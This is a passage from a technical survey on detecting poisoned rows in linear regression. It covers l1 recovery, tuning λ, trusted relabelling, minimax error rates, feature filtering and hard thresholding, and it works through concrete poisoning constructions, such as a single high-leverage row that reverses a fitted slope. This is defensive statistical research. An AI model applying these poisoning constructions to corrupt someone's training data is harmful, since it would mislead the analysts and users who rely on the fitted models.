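The gap widens with more features. Suppose there are 100 Gaussian features and the poisoner controls a random 15% of the rows. For a typical good row, x_j has length about 10, and the incoherence sum is about 0.8 × 10 × 0.15/0.85, or 1.4. The poisoner can pick one honest row and choose the sign of every error so that all the leftovers push that row's residual the same way. Whenever λ is small enough for the method to flag all the bad rows, the method then flags the honest row too, even if the labels contain no noise. Given enough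 rows, pure l1 regression would still return the exact coefficients here, so the poisoner can get an honest user flagged without damaging the model. One false flag among thousands of correct ones is a mild failure for the company but a more serious one for the user. In general, the bad fraction at which the poisoner can get an honest row flagged shrinks roughly as 1/√p, where p is the number of features.

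Other ways of building the list have similar limits. *Robust Linear Regression Analysis* (2014) proves exact recovery for a greedy method that adds suspect rows to the list one at a time. The proof's condition depends on the smallest angle between the feature columns and the error patterns that the bad rows can produce. The squared sine of that angle is the smallest eigenvalue of M_TT. In the paper's simulations, the condition held up to about 14% outliers without noise and 13% with it.

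### Choosing λ without knowing the noise

The value of λ in the theorems depends on R and α, which the analyst doesn't know. The usual way to set a lasso penalty is cross-validation, which holds out some rows, fits the rest with several values of λ, and keeps the value that best predicts the held-out labels. Those labels come from the same poisoned pool, so the poisoner can influence which λ is chosen.

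Cross-validation also aims at the wrong target. A fit with a very small λ may predict very well while flagging almost every row. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues indeed found that cross-validation tended to pick very small values. They propose a different procedure:

1. Start with λ at twice the largest least-squares residual, which is high enough that no row gets flagged.
2. Run l1 recovery, set the flagged rows aside, and refit the remaining l rows by least squares.
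3. Estimate the noise by σ̂, the median absolute residual of those l rows multiplied by l/(l − p).
4. Stop if their largest absolute residual is at most (5/(2c̄))·√(ln 2n)·σ̂. Otherwise, halve λ and return to step 2.

The median is a reliable reference because a minority of bad rows can't move it far. The theorems make halving λ safe. Let λ* be the smallest value they allow. If the errors are large enough, recovery is exact for every λ between λ* and 2λ*, and a sequence that halves at each step can't skip that interval. Subset recovery holds until the sequence reaches the interval, so the procedure has not flagged any good row by then. It needs only on the order of log n rounds.

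Using the constant c̄ removes the need to know σ. It has to be small enough that the fraction of bad rows plus the probability that a noise term is smaller than c̄σ in absolute value stays below one half. If the noise is Gaussian and up to a third of the rows may be bad, c̄ can be about 0.2.

A cautiously small c̄ makes the stopping rule very lenient. With n = 10,000 and c̄ = 0.2, the procedure stops when no remaining residual exceeds 39 times the median, which is about 26σ if few rows are bad. If a poisoner shifts 100 labels by 20σ each, the first check passes and the procedure returns an empty list. An analyst confident that very few rows are bad can raise c̄ to nearly 0.67, which lowers the cutoff to about 8σ.

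The formal guarantee for this procedure holds only under narrow conditions. First, n must be at least of order p² (times logarithmic factors), so 1,000 features require millions of rows. Second, even with the best choice of c̄, every error must exceed 7.5σ√(ln 2n), which is 23.6σ at n = 10,000. Third, the largest error must stay below a cap that falls as the number of bad rows rises. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sample-size requirement and the cap come from one step of the proof, which treats M as nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. Each residual is then close to that row's own error plus its own noise, so the proof in effect assumes that masking is negligible.

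The minimum and the cap leave little room between them. With the stated constants, Gaussian noise, a million rows and ten features, both can hold only if about 60 rows or fewer are bad. With only 10,000 rows, they can't both hold if even one row is bad. This limit comes more from the proof than from the procedure, which worked in simulations with far higher fractions of bad rows. But the theorem gives no guarantee at the scale of a serious poisoning attack. The cap is also an odd assumption, because a poisoner can make an error as large as they like.

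Another option is to avoid estimating σ. *Inference robust to outliers with l1-norm penalization* (2019) describes an l1-penalised estimator whose penalty doesn't depend on the noise variance. When there are no outliers, the estimator is asymptotically as precise as least squares. However, the paper gives confidence statements about β, not about which rows are bad.

### Errors small enough to hide

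The minimum error size is partly due to the noise itself, not just the proof. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of n noise terms is on average no more than about σ√(2 ln 2n), which is 4.45σ for n = 10,000. A λ much below that level would flag good rows by chance, so a method that avoids this has to leave errors well below 4.45σ unflagged.

The theorem doesn't guarantee catching errors just above that level either. Its margin makes λ at least 8.9σ. If 100 rows are bad, the noise on one of them may offset about 3σ of its error, so the guarantee starts at around 12σ even when leverage and α are negligible. The explicit bound for random features is much worse, because one step of its proof introduces a factor of √t. With 100 bad rows among 10,000, it requires errors of more than 60σ.

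Many small errors can still do harm if they all push the same way. Take 10,000 rows with one standard normal feature, and let a poisoner shift 100 labels by 2σ each, upwards where x is positive and downwards where it is negative. Almost none of these rows crosses the threshold, so l1 recovery treats them as ordinary data and behaves like least squares. The slope moves by

2σ · Σ_{bad}|x_i| / Σ_{all}x_i².

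If the 100 rows are random, |x_i| averages 0.80 and the slope moves by about 0.016σ. If the poisoner picks the 100 rows with the largest |x_i|, the average is 2.89 and the slope moves by 0.058σ. Without poisoning, the standard error of the slope is 0.01σ.

A shift of 0.058σ hardly matters for predicting single labels, since each label carries noise of size σ anyway. But the shift is nearly six standard errors, so someone testing whether the slope is zero would find a highly significant effect where none exists.

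Lowering λ to catch these errors flags too many good rows. At λ = 2σ, about half of the 100 bad rows exceed the threshold, but so do about 450 of the 9,900 good ones, which means about 90% of the flagged rows would be good.

More data doesn't help either if the poisoner keeps the same share of it. With a million rows and the top 1% poisoned, the slope still moves by 0.058σ, but the standard error falls to 0.001σ, so the shift is now 58 standard errors. The noise bound also rises to 5.4σ, so each bad row can be off by slightly more without standing out from the noise.

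In the movie-ratings example, suppose that honest ratings on a five-star scale vary by about one star (σ) around the model's predictions. A malicious rating can then be wrong by at most four stars, or about 4σ. Some honest viewers also give one star to a film that everyone else likes. If the company judges each rating on its own, it can't meet the size condition for exact recovery, however the hired users behave.

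### Adding rows with trusted labels

The company could also pay an expert for labels that it knows to be correct. Zhang and colleagues add m such trusted rows, with features X̃ and labels ỹ, to the objective:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ − γ‖² + (w/2)‖ỹ − X̃β‖² + λ‖γ‖₁ over β and γ.

The trusted rows have no γ term, so the fit can't treat them as errors. The weight w sets how much each trusted row counts relative to an ordinary row.

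The matrix A in the incoherence condition becomes A + wX̃ᵀX̃. For a film with one coefficient and 20 ratings, 11 of them from hired users, the incoherence sum α is 11/9, or 1.22, and the condition fails. Adding three trusted ratings with weight 1 lowers α to 11/12. The condition then barely holds, and λ would have to be twelve times the noise because the factor 1/(1 − α) is 12. Twenty trusted ratings reduce this factor to 1.6.

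Trusted ratings of other films would not help with this one. Zhang and colleagues show the same for a more general case, where the rows point in perpendicular directions and only trusted rows in the directions of the bad rows help. A trusted row with a feature vector half as long counts for a quarter as much.

Adding trusted rows never lowers the minimum eigenvalue, but adding only a few can raise the incoherence. In one example with three features, two bad rows and six good ones, adding two trusted rows raises the incoherence from 0.96 to 1.28, so the dataset no longer meets the incoherence condition. Adding many trusted rows drawn from the same distribution as the rest reliably lowers the incoherence, by a factor of about 1 + wm/(n − t).

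At weight 1, 500 trusted rows among 10,000 would reduce the incoherence by only about 5%. A larger weight w reduces it more but also multiplies the noise in the trusted labels. Once w exceeds the ratio of the ordinary labels' noise variance to the trusted labels', λ has to be raised, which makes small errors harder to catch. If the noise in the expert's labels has one-fifth the standard deviation of the noise in ordinary ones, w can be 25 before this happens, and the 500 trusted rows cut the incoherence by more than half. The best weight in general is an open question.

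Trusted rows help less against the small errors described above. In the example with 10,000 rows, an analyst could fit the slope on trusted rows alone and compare the two estimates. If the trusted labels are as noisy as the others, the analyst would need nearly 1,400 of them to detect a shift of 0.058σ at two standard errors. Even then, the comparison would show that the slope had shifted but not which rows were responsible.

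### Choosing which rows to relabel

The expert in the movie example can only rate films that exist, so the trusted rows must share their features with rows already in the data. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of rows as a game between a debugger and a poisoner. The debugger picks a set D of m rows and obtains their correct labels. The poisoner knows D and may change any t labels in the original pool by any amount. There is no noise, and the fit must match the trusted labels exactly while minimising ‖γ‖₁. The number m is smaller than p, since correct labels for p linearly independent rows would determine β* without the poisoned data.

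The debugger is safe if, for every set K of t rows,

Σ_{i in K} |x_i·v| < Σ_{i not in K} |x_i·v|

for every direction v that changes some prediction but leaves the predictions on D unchanged. This is the half-weight condition from the noiseless theory, restricted to the directions that the trusted labels leave open. Zhang and colleagues state it in terms of the null space of a matrix. They prove that it is also necessary for getting the sign of every error right: if it fails, some choice of t errors makes the fitted γ wrong in at least one sign.

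The fit must match a trusted label exactly, so one correct rating from the expert fixes the coefficient of the film with 20 ratings, and the 11 hired users can no longer change it. But the poisoner can target a film that the expert didn't rate. If every film has 20 ratings and the poisoner can buy 11, having the expert label fewer than p rows always leaves some film open to attack.

Gaussian features are no easier to defend. With many rows per feature, all directions are about equally vulnerable, so the poisoner's limit stays near 0.239 until all of them are closed. Relabelling helps most when a few coefficients are much more vulnerable than the rest.

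The debugger can find a good D by solving a two-level integer program. At the inner level, the poisoner chooses the direction v and the set K to maximize the left-hand sum minus the right-hand sum, with every |x_i·v| capped at 1 to keep the maximum finite. If the poisoner can do no better than v = 0, D is safe. At the outer level, the debugger chooses D to minimize that maximum. Binary variables record which rows are in D, which are in K, and the sign of each x_i·v.

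Zhang and colleagues solved the outer level by trying every possible D. Picking 5 rows out of 100 this way requires solving about 75 million inner problems. For larger datasets, they point to faster algorithms for this type of program, and suggest using random or high-leverage rows where the program finds no safe choice. The poisoner can't predict a random choice, an advantage the game leaves out. The guarantee covers only noiseless data. They list the noisy case as an open problem, along with strategies that choose the next row after seeing the previous label.

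### Trusted labels as a test

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) introduced an earlier method, DUTI, in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*. It searches for the smallest change to the training labels, measured by the l1 norm, that would make the retrained model predict the trusted labels correctly. DUTI trains the model only on the corrected labels and uses the trusted items to test the result, while the two-pool regression trains on both. Another term in DUTI's objective requires the retrained model to agree with its own corrected labels.

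In general, this is a nested optimisation problem, because each candidate correction requires retraining the model. For kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of least squares, the trained model has an explicit formula and the whole problem reduces to a weighted lasso. DUTI also halves its penalty at each round, but it stops when it has flagged more rows than a human expert is willing to examine. It doesn't need to estimate the noise, because the expert makes the final decision.

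DUTI mainly targets systematic errors, where the bad labels agree with one another and none looks like an outlier. A few trusted items that contradict the pattern can expose it. There is no theorem on when the rows DUTI flags are actually mislabeled, and Zhang, Zhu and Wright describe three cases in which it flags only correctly labeled rows. The model may be too simple for the true pattern, it may overfit, or the trusted items may lie where there is little training data. In each case, the trained model gets a trusted item wrong although every training label is correct, and DUTI changes some of those labels to compensate.

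Both approaches depend on the trusted labels being right. In the two-pool regression, trusted rows have a squared loss with no γ to absorb an error, so a single wrong trusted label can move the coefficients arbitrarily far. If the trusted rows come from people checking existing labels, some mistakes will get through. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), human experts filtered out 91.67% of the image-classification examples that an attacker had poisoned by changing only the label. At that rate, if 25 of 500 candidate rows were bad, about two would remain in the trusted pool.

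Evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from image classifiers. *SAGE* cites tests by Zeng and colleagues in which five defences that rely on a clean reference set collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. Other methods degrade more slowly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector for inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. Its score measures how often it ranks such an input as more suspicious than a clean one. For one version of the detector, the score fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. Another version's score fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878.

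## Proofs on a poisoner who reads the data or writes whole rows

A poisoner who can move the coefficients also has some control over which rows l1 recovery flags. How far the coefficients can move depends on what the poisoner knows and what they are allowed to change. For each kind of poisoner, statisticians look for the smallest error in β that any method can guarantee against the worst attack.

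The table gives this error for Gaussian features and Gaussian noise, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the error of l1 methods, meaning l1 regression or l1 recovery with a well-chosen λ.

| Poisoner | Best possible error in β | Error of l1 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | σ√(p/(n(1−ε)²)) | Same |
| Label-adaptive, on rows picked by chance | σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)) | σ(√(p/n) + ε) |
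| Label-adaptive, on rows of the poisoner's choice | σ(√(p/n) + ε) | Same, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Row-writing | σ(√(p/n) + ε) | Unlimited |

In the second formula, e is the base of the natural logarithm. The oblivious formula holds for any fraction ε of bad rows, given enough rows, while the others need ε to be small. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the rate for randomly chosen rows and the lower bound for rows the poisoner chooses, and they compare both with earlier results.

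With ten features and 10% bad labels, and ignoring constants, growing the dataset from 10,000 rows to 100 million reduces the error against an oblivious poisoner a hundredfold, from 0.035σ to 0.00035σ. Against a label-adaptive poisoner whose rows are chosen by chance, the error falls only from 0.09σ to 0.03σ. If the poisoner picks the rows, it falls from 0.13σ to 0.10σ, and more data can't lower it further. That is why the small hidden errors in the last section kept biasing the slope however large the dataset became.

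Letting the poisoner write features as well as labels doesn't change the best possible error. l1 methods lose all protection, but other algorithms nearly reach that error in polynomial time.

### Errors that ignore the features

When the errors don't depend on the features, their pulls on the estimate mostly cancel and add up to only about √n. The clean rows' resistance to any move away from β* grows in proportion to n(1−ε). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the oblivious formula, an error proportional to 1/(√n(1−ε)). With 90% bad labels, an analyst therefore needs 100 times as many rows as with clean data to reach the same accuracy.

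Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study whether an analyst can manage with fewer rows when the clean labels carry no noise. With unlimited computing time, about p/(1−ε) rows are enough. The best efficient algorithms known need about p/(1−ε)². The paper proves that any efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs at least about √p/(1−ε)² rows. With 100 features and 1% clean labels, and leaving out constants and logarithms, 10,000 rows are enough given unlimited computing time, known efficient algorithms need a million, and the proved minimum for efficient algorithms that use only averages is 100,000. The paper conjectures that a million is the right order for efficient algorithms.

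The proof uses errors on an evenly spaced grid, with frequencies that follow a bell curve. Zero is one of the grid points, so some labels are exactly right, but averages over the data are almost the same as they would be under ordinary Gaussian noise. This obstacle matters when clean labels are scarce, but when most are clean, 1/(1−ε) is below 2 and unlimited computing would help little.

### Why it matters who picks the rows

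Suppose there is one standard Gaussian feature and the true slope is either 2 or 2 + δ. At a given x, the honest labels follow one of two bell curves whose centres are δ|x| apart. A poisoner who controls enough of the labels at that x can fill in the difference between the curves, so that the labels look the same whichever slope is true. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this takes at most a fraction δ|x|/(σ√(2π)) of the labels.

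If the rows are picked at random, the poisoner controls the same share ε at every x. With that share, the poisoner can hide the difference up to about |x| = 2.5σε/δ, but rows with much larger features still reveal the true slope. A bigger dataset contains more of these rows, and more extreme ones, so the poisoner can hide only a smaller δ. The largest of n Gaussian values grows only like √(2 log n), however, which explains the logarithm in the table.

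A poisoner who picks the rows can corrupt more labels where |x| is large and fewer where it is small. Averaged over all x, they need to corrupt at most a share δ/(πσ) of the labels to hide a slope difference of δ. Corrupting 10% of the labels can therefore hide a difference of 0.1πσ, or about 0.31σ. If σ is 1, the data look exactly the same whether the true slope is 2 or 2.31, no matter how many rows there are.

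The same construction makes it impossible to identify the poisoned rows. The poisoned labels all lie closer to the line with slope 2.31 if the true slope is 2, and closer to the line with slope 2 if the true slope is 2.31. The data look the same in both cases, so a list of exactly the poisoned rows in one case contains only honest rows in the other.

In the movie-ratings example, the difference is between a competitor who takes over a random sample of accounts and one who decides which films to target. Specialists have confused the two. A 2020 paper claimed to prove that the σε term is unavoidable even when the poisoned rows are chosen at random, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its proof let the poisoner change the distribution of the features.

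### The value of extreme features

With a single feature, a simple method reaches the best rate for chance rows. It discards every row with |x| below some cutoff t and runs l1 regression on the rest. Corrupted labels can shift the predictions on the remaining rows by about σε. Because |x| is at least t in those rows, the slope moves by only about σε/t. A higher cutoff reduces the damage but leaves fewer rows. With 10,000 rows and 10% bad labels, the recommended cutoff is about 1.5, which keeps around 1,300 rows.

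This reverses the usual advice in robust statistics to distrust extreme rows, and it works only because the poisoner can't change the features. The error falls faster when extreme values are more common. For features with Laplace tails, which are heavier than Gaussian tails, the error term is ε divided by the logarithm instead of by its square root.

With many features, all Gaussian feature vectors have nearly the same length, about √p, so there is no single group of extreme rows to keep. Each row is extreme in some directions and ordinary in others, so the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues examines each direction v separately, using only the rows with |x_i·v| ≥ t. For a candidate β and each direction, it computes the fraction of all rows that pass this cutoff and have a residual with the same sign as x_i·v. The candidate's score is the lowest such fraction over all directions, and the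 method picks the β with the highest score. Searching all directions takes far too long when p is large.

The same paper gives evidence that no fast method can do as well. If an efficient algorithm uses the data only through averages and reaches an error of σδ, with δ well below ε, the number of rows it needs grows like p raised to a power proportional to (ε/δ)². With unlimited computing, the number grows only in proportion to p. The paper proves a similar limit for tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. These two classes cover most standard techniques, but not every possible algorithm.

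In practice, l1 regression estimates the coefficients about as accurately as any fast method is likely to when the poisoner changes only labels. That accuracy doesn't guarantee that the method flags the right rows.

### One row is enough

The results are very different when the poisoner can write features. In the earlier five-row example, correcting the label of row 3 to 6 makes all five rows follow y = 2x. A poisoner then adds a sixth row with x = 20 and y = −20.

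At slope 2, the sixth row has a residual of −60 and the other rows fit perfectly. At slope −1, the sixth row fits perfectly and the clean rows have residuals of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which sum to 45. Raising the slope from −1 by a small amount d would reduce that sum by 15d but add 20d to the sixth row's absolute residual. l1 regression therefore returns a slope of −1 and flags every clean row instead of the poisoned one.

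A label of −20 million would have produced a slope of −1 million. The poisoner only needs a feature larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the other rows' features, which is possible in a dataset of any size. With Gaussian features, a poisoner limited to labels had to corrupt about 23.9% of them to gain this much control. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad rows that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, is 1/n here, which is effectively zero. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) cites classical results showing that convex methods such as Huber and l1 regression have the same weakness.

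Changing λ doesn't help detect the poisoned row. In l1 recovery, a row with residual r pulls on the slope with strength |x|·|r| when |r| is below λ, and |x|λ when it is above. At the fitted slope, the pulls balance. The five clean rows together can pull with a strength of at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)λ = 15λ. The poisoned row has x = 20, so it balances them with a residual of at most 15λ/20 = 0.75λ, which is below the threshold for every λ.

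| λ | Slope | Rows flagged | Residual of the poisoned row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.75 |
| 5 | −0.82 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −3.64 |
| 10 | −0.68 | 4, 5 | −6.38 |
| 14 | −0.64 | None | −7.25 |

Raising λ only removes clean rows from the list. At λ = 14 the list is empty and the fit is ordinary least squares, which still gives a negative slope.

She and Owen's adjustment, which lowers each row's threshold to λ√(1 − h_i), rescues this example. The poisoned row's leverage h_i is 400/455, or 0.88, so its pull can't exceed about 7λ, roughly half of what the clean rows can exert together. For any λ below about 20, the method then flags only the poisoned row. But the poisoner can add the same row twice. Each copy then has a leverage of only 0.47, because the two copies share their influence on the fit. Together they can exert a pull of up to 29λ, and for small λ the slope returns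 to nearly −1. The Hawkins-Bradu-Kass data, an artificial dataset for testing outlier detection, contain a group of high-leverage outliers of this kind.

With noisy labels, the poisoner can also avoid a suspiciously long list of flagged rows. Suppose 10,000 honest rows have one standard Gaussian feature, the noise level is 1, and λ is 4.3, the classical benchmark for this many rows. The poisoner adds one row with x = 10,000 and the label that would be correct if the slope were 0.5 higher. The fitted slope rises by 0.5, or 50 standard errors. The poisoned row stays below the threshold and about one honest row crosses it, which would give an analyst little reason to worry.

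### Filtering the features first

A feature of 10,000 is easy to notice when nearly all the others lie between −4 and 4. Pensia and colleagues turn this observation into a method with a proof:

1. Split the rows into two halves, subtract each row in one half from its partner in the other, and divide by √2. This makes the noise symmetric.
2. Find the direction in which the features are most spread out. If the spread is larger than honest data would show, delete rows at random, with a higher chance of deletion for rows far out in that direction. Repeat until no direction has too much spread.
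3. Run Huber regression on the rows that remain.

The filter in step 2 ignores the labels. After it runs, no small group of rows has much weight in any direction, so the half-weight condition, which protects l1 regression against wrong labels, can hold again if the bad fraction is small enough. The poisoner can still write features, but those that survive the filter look much like honest ones, so each poisoned row affects the fit about as much as an honest row could.

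For Gaussian features, the error is at most about σ(√(p/n) + ε√log(1/ε)). With 1% bad rows and plenty of data, this is about 0.02σ ignoring constants, compared with 0.01σ for the best possible method. So an old method run after a cleaning step is nearly optimal against a poisoner who sees everything and can replace any rows.

The guarantee requires the honest data to have features with mean zero, a known covariance and fourth moments below a known limit, and noise that is independent of the features. The analyst must also supply a Huber threshold that suits the noise level and an upper limit on the fraction of bad rows, and this limit must be below some small constant. The number of rows must exceed the number of features, p, by a factor of at least order log p.

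Of these conditions, the known covariance seems the hardest to meet in practice. If the analyst knows it only to within a constant factor, the ε term in the bound becomes √ε, or 0.1σ when 1% of rows are bad. Pensia and colleagues cite evidence that efficient algorithms need about p² rows to do better, because a large spread in one direction may come from poisoned rows or just from a feature that varies a lot.

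Filtering doesn't identify the bad rows either, because it deletes rows with unusual features whether or not their labels are wrong, and keeps rows with ordinary features and false labels. In the movie-ratings example, it might delete the row of an honest viewer with eccentric tastes. An unusual row may also be harmless. Pensia and colleagues show that if someone corrupts only the features, without regard to the noise, and the labels follow the true model for the corrupted features, the error doesn't grow with ε.

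The filter also deletes the rows that are most valuable when only the labels are corrupt. An analyst should give extreme rows extra weight if the features can be trusted and remove them otherwise. The proofs provide no way to tell from the data whether the features can be trusted.

Pensia and colleagues tested the filter on 200 rows with 40 features, using heavy-tailed features and noise. They gave 20 rows a label of 200, and in ten of those they also set every feature to 10. They left the features of the other ten unchanged so that a filter couldn't remove all the false labels just by finding strange features. The filter deleted 30 rows. Over 50,000 repetitions, it substantially improved both Huber regression and least trimmed squares, a method that fits only the rows with the smallest residuals. The true coefficient vector had length 1, while the error of ordinary least squares was never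 below 18 and that of unfiltered least trimmed squares reached 16.

This is encouraging, but the attack was an easy test. All ten rows with false features were at the same distant point, and they were not designed to get past the filter.

*RobustLDS* applies a similar idea to time series, where the model predicts each observation from the one before it. Each corrupted observation affects up to two rows, because it serves as the label in one and as the features in the next. The method first drops any pair of consecutive observations that contains a very large value. It then fits the model and an error vector for each time step together, penalising the sum of the lengths of those vectors. The proof covers only the weaker adversary, who must choose which observations to corrupt before seeing the data. Even against this adversary, if the corrupted fraction stays fixed, the error bound doesn't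 shrink to zero as the series gets longer.

### When there are more features than rows

Filtering by spread needs enough rows to measure the spread in every direction. A genetics study, for example, may have thousands of features but only hundreds of rows. In such cases, analysts usually assume that only k of the p true coefficients are nonzero and try to find which ones. The standard tool is the lasso, here with its l1 penalty on β. Adding a second l1 penalty, on the errors γ, adapts l1 recovery to this setting. Some papers call this method Justice Pursuit.

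Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, prove that one corrupted row can make this method select the wrong features, however the analyst tunes it. The same holds for any method that minimises a standard convex loss under a convex constraint on the coefficients, provided β* satisfies the constraint.

Their attack starts from a false model that moves the k nonzero coefficients to k irrelevant features. The penalty is the same for every feature, so the true and false models have equal penalties. The poisoner then writes a row with zeros in the relevant features, huge values in the irrelevant ones, and the label that the false model predicts. The false model fits this row exactly, so its only loss is on the clean rows, and that loss doesn't depend on the size of the poisoned values. Any model that uses only the relevant features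 predicts zero for the poisoned row and misses its label by a huge margin. If the values are large enough, every such model has a higher loss than the false one.

A poisoned row with huge entries is easy to remove, but Chen and colleagues also built an attack without obvious outliers. They generated 1,600 honest rows with 4,000 features, only ten of which were relevant to the label. In the poisoned rows, the labels followed the true coefficients with their signs reversed, and the relevant features were only three times their typical size. The poisoner chose values for the irrelevant features so that a false model, already fitted to the clean data, also matched the poisoned rows exactly.

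The researchers then tried two repairs before running the l1 method. One shrank the largest entries in the feature matrix to unit size, and the other deleted the rows with the most large entries. Neither helped much. When more than about 4% of the rows were poisoned, the l1 methods returned coefficients close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions, one can't reliably spot outliers without already knowing which features matter.

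Unlimited computing power doesn't fully solve the problem either. A brute-force search could try every set of k features and every way of discarding the suspected number of bad rows, then keep the combination with the smallest squared error. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which this search fails once the number of poisoned rows reaches about 3n/(k + 1), where n is the number of honest rows. When k is 100, that is about 3% of n.

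The search fails because it selects for a good fit, and the poisoner can write rows that fit a false model perfectly. In the paper's example, the noise variance equals k, and the false model replaces one relevant feature with an irrelevant one. This raises the average squared error on honest rows from k to only k + 2. But under the false model, the search can discard some noisy honest rows and keep the same number of poisoned rows, which have no error. With enough poisoned rows, the false model has the smaller total squared error.

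Their own method is much simpler. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's value by the label in every row, discards the products with the largest absolute values, and adds up the rest. It then selects the k features with the largest sums. It discards as many products as there may be poisoned rows, which limits the influence of any poisoned rows that remain. This method tolerates on the order of n/(√k log p) poisoned rows.

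For large k, this is more than brute force can handle. But the comparison leaves out constants, and √k log p is smaller than k only when k exceeds (log p)². With 4,000 features, k must exceed about 69, but the simulation used k = 10. The method clearly beat the l1 methods in that simulation, which didn't include brute force.

These results concern which features a method selects, not which rows it flags. They still cast doubt on flagging, because a model built on the wrong features gives misleading residuals. In these attacks, the poisoned rows are the ones the false model fits exactly.

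### Keeping the data secret

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that hiding training data can significantly limit a poisoner. They also study a poisoner who adds a limited number of rows to change which features the lasso selects.

Deng and colleagues compare two versions of this attack. In both, the poisoner knows the learning algorithm and the exact distribution of the honest data. A data-aware poisoner also sees the honest rows before writing their own, while a data-oblivious poisoner writes without seeing them. Deng and colleagues prove that the data-aware poisoner is strictly stronger for Gaussian data. In their experiments, though, a poisoner who knew 20% of the dataset sometimes did little better than one who knew none of it.

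Seeing the sample helps the poisoner because, in any dataset, some irrelevant features will by chance come close to being selected by the lasso. A poisoner who can see the data knows which ones would be selected after only a small change to the data.

A "data-oblivious" attacker is much more capable than the oblivious poisoner in the table above. This attacker writes whole rows, can coordinate labels with features, and lacks only knowledge of the other rows.

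Secrecy also does nothing against the one-row attack on l1 regression. The poisoner only needs a feature larger than all the honest ones combined, and can choose one from a rough guess at the size of the dataset. Deng and colleagues rule this out by requiring the absolute values in each added row to sum to at most 1. For secrecy to help, a company therefore also has to limit the size of the rows it accepts.

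## Tests on regression data with planted outliers

High-leverage rows make l1 recovery fail even in data that nobody designed to attack it. The Hawkins-Bradu-Kass data, published in 1984, have 75 rows, and rows 1 to 14 have unusual features. The labels are 10 units too high in rows 1 to 10 but correct in rows 11 to 14.

She and Owen ran l1 recovery on these data with the leverage-adjusted threshold σ̂√(2(1 − h_i) log n). They took the noise estimate σ̂ from least trimmed squares so that the outliers couldn't inflate it. The method flagged rows 11 to 14, whose labels are correct, and missed all ten bad rows. The ten distant bad rows outweigh the four distant correct ones, so the fit passes close to the bad labels and the four correct labels look far too low.

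Over the whole range of λ, l1 recovery swamps rows 11 to 14 and very probably masks rows 1 to 10. She and Owen add that the l1 method "hardly works for any benchmark dataset in the outlier detection literature". Those benchmarks probably lean towards difficult cases, since an easy dataset makes a poor test.

Replacing soft thresholding with hard thresholding solves the problem. Hard thresholding sets γ_i to the full residual r when |r| > λ, without shrinking it by λ, and still sets γ_i to zero when |r| ≤ λ. With the same σ̂, and starting from γ = 0, it flagged exactly rows 1 to 10 and estimated their errors to be between 9.7 and 10.8.

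Hard thresholding leaves a flagged row with no residual, so the row no longer influences the fit, whereas soft thresholding leaves it some influence. The penalty corresponding to hard thresholding is λ²/2 for each flagged row, however large its error. The total penalty therefore depends only on the number of flagged rows again, and the objective is no longer convex.

### What hard thresholding costs

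A nonconvex objective can have several local minima, and the starting point determines which one the algorithm reaches. In the example with five clean rows on the line y = 2x and a poisoned row at x = 20, y = −20, l1 recovery gives a negative slope at every λ. With λ = 6 and γ initialized to 0, hard thresholding starts at the least-squares slope of −0.64 and flags rows 3, 4, 5 and the poisoned row. Only the residuals of rows 1 and 2 then change the slope, and they raise it. As the slope rises, the algorithm stops flagging the other clean rows, and it ends at a slope of 2 with only the poisoned row flagged.

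If the same algorithm starts at a slope of −1, it stops at −0.96 and flags rows 3, 4 and 5 but not the poisoned row. The objective is about 76 there and 18 at the correct answer, but no single step of the algorithm leads from one to the other. If the poisoner adds three copies of the row, the algorithm fails from γ = 0 at every λ. Any threshold low enough to flag the copies also flags all the clean rows, and the slope never changes.

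For this reason, She and Owen normally start from a robust fit. Computing the most robust fits takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, and they already consider 15 features large. For bigger problems they use a faster procedure by Peña and Yohai, whose breakdown point nobody has firmly established. If the starting fit is wrong, hard thresholding may not correct it.

Their simulations show how much a good starting point can improve the method. They generated 1,000 rows with 15 features, put all the bad rows at one distant point, and raised each bad label by 5σ. They compared hard thresholding with four established robust regressions. The table gives the percentage of bad rows each method missed when that point was at the farther of two positions.

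| Method | 10 bad rows | 100 bad rows | 200 bad rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard thresholding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gervini and Yohai's one-step method | 3.6 | 12.2 | 24.1 |
| MM-estimator | 3.4 | 20.0 | 96.0 |
| Least trimmed squares | 1.4 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| S1S estimator | 5.7 | 95.5 | 100.0 |

The first three methods in the table used the same starting fit, so the start alone doesn't explain the advantage of hard thresholding.

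With 10 bad rows, the method also flagged about seven of the 990 good ones (0.7%), so roughly 40% of the flagged rows were good. She and Owen accept this because a missed outlier can badly distort the fit, while losing a good row reduces precision only a little. A company that bans the raters it flags would be less willing to accept it, because it would be banning honest raters.

### Random errors and a second hyperplane

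l1 recovery did much better in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, largely because nobody gave the bad rows unusual features. They used one synthetic dataset with 15 Gaussian features and three sets of real features from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. The real features described a power plant, temperature forecasts, and songs whose release year is to be predicted (the YearPredictionMSD data). In every case, Zhang and colleagues generated the labels themselves from a random linear model with σ = 0.1, then added large errors of random sign to some of them.

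They measured how many bad rows each dataset could hold before mutual incoherence failed.

| Dataset | Features | Bad fraction at which incoherence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | About 20–25% |
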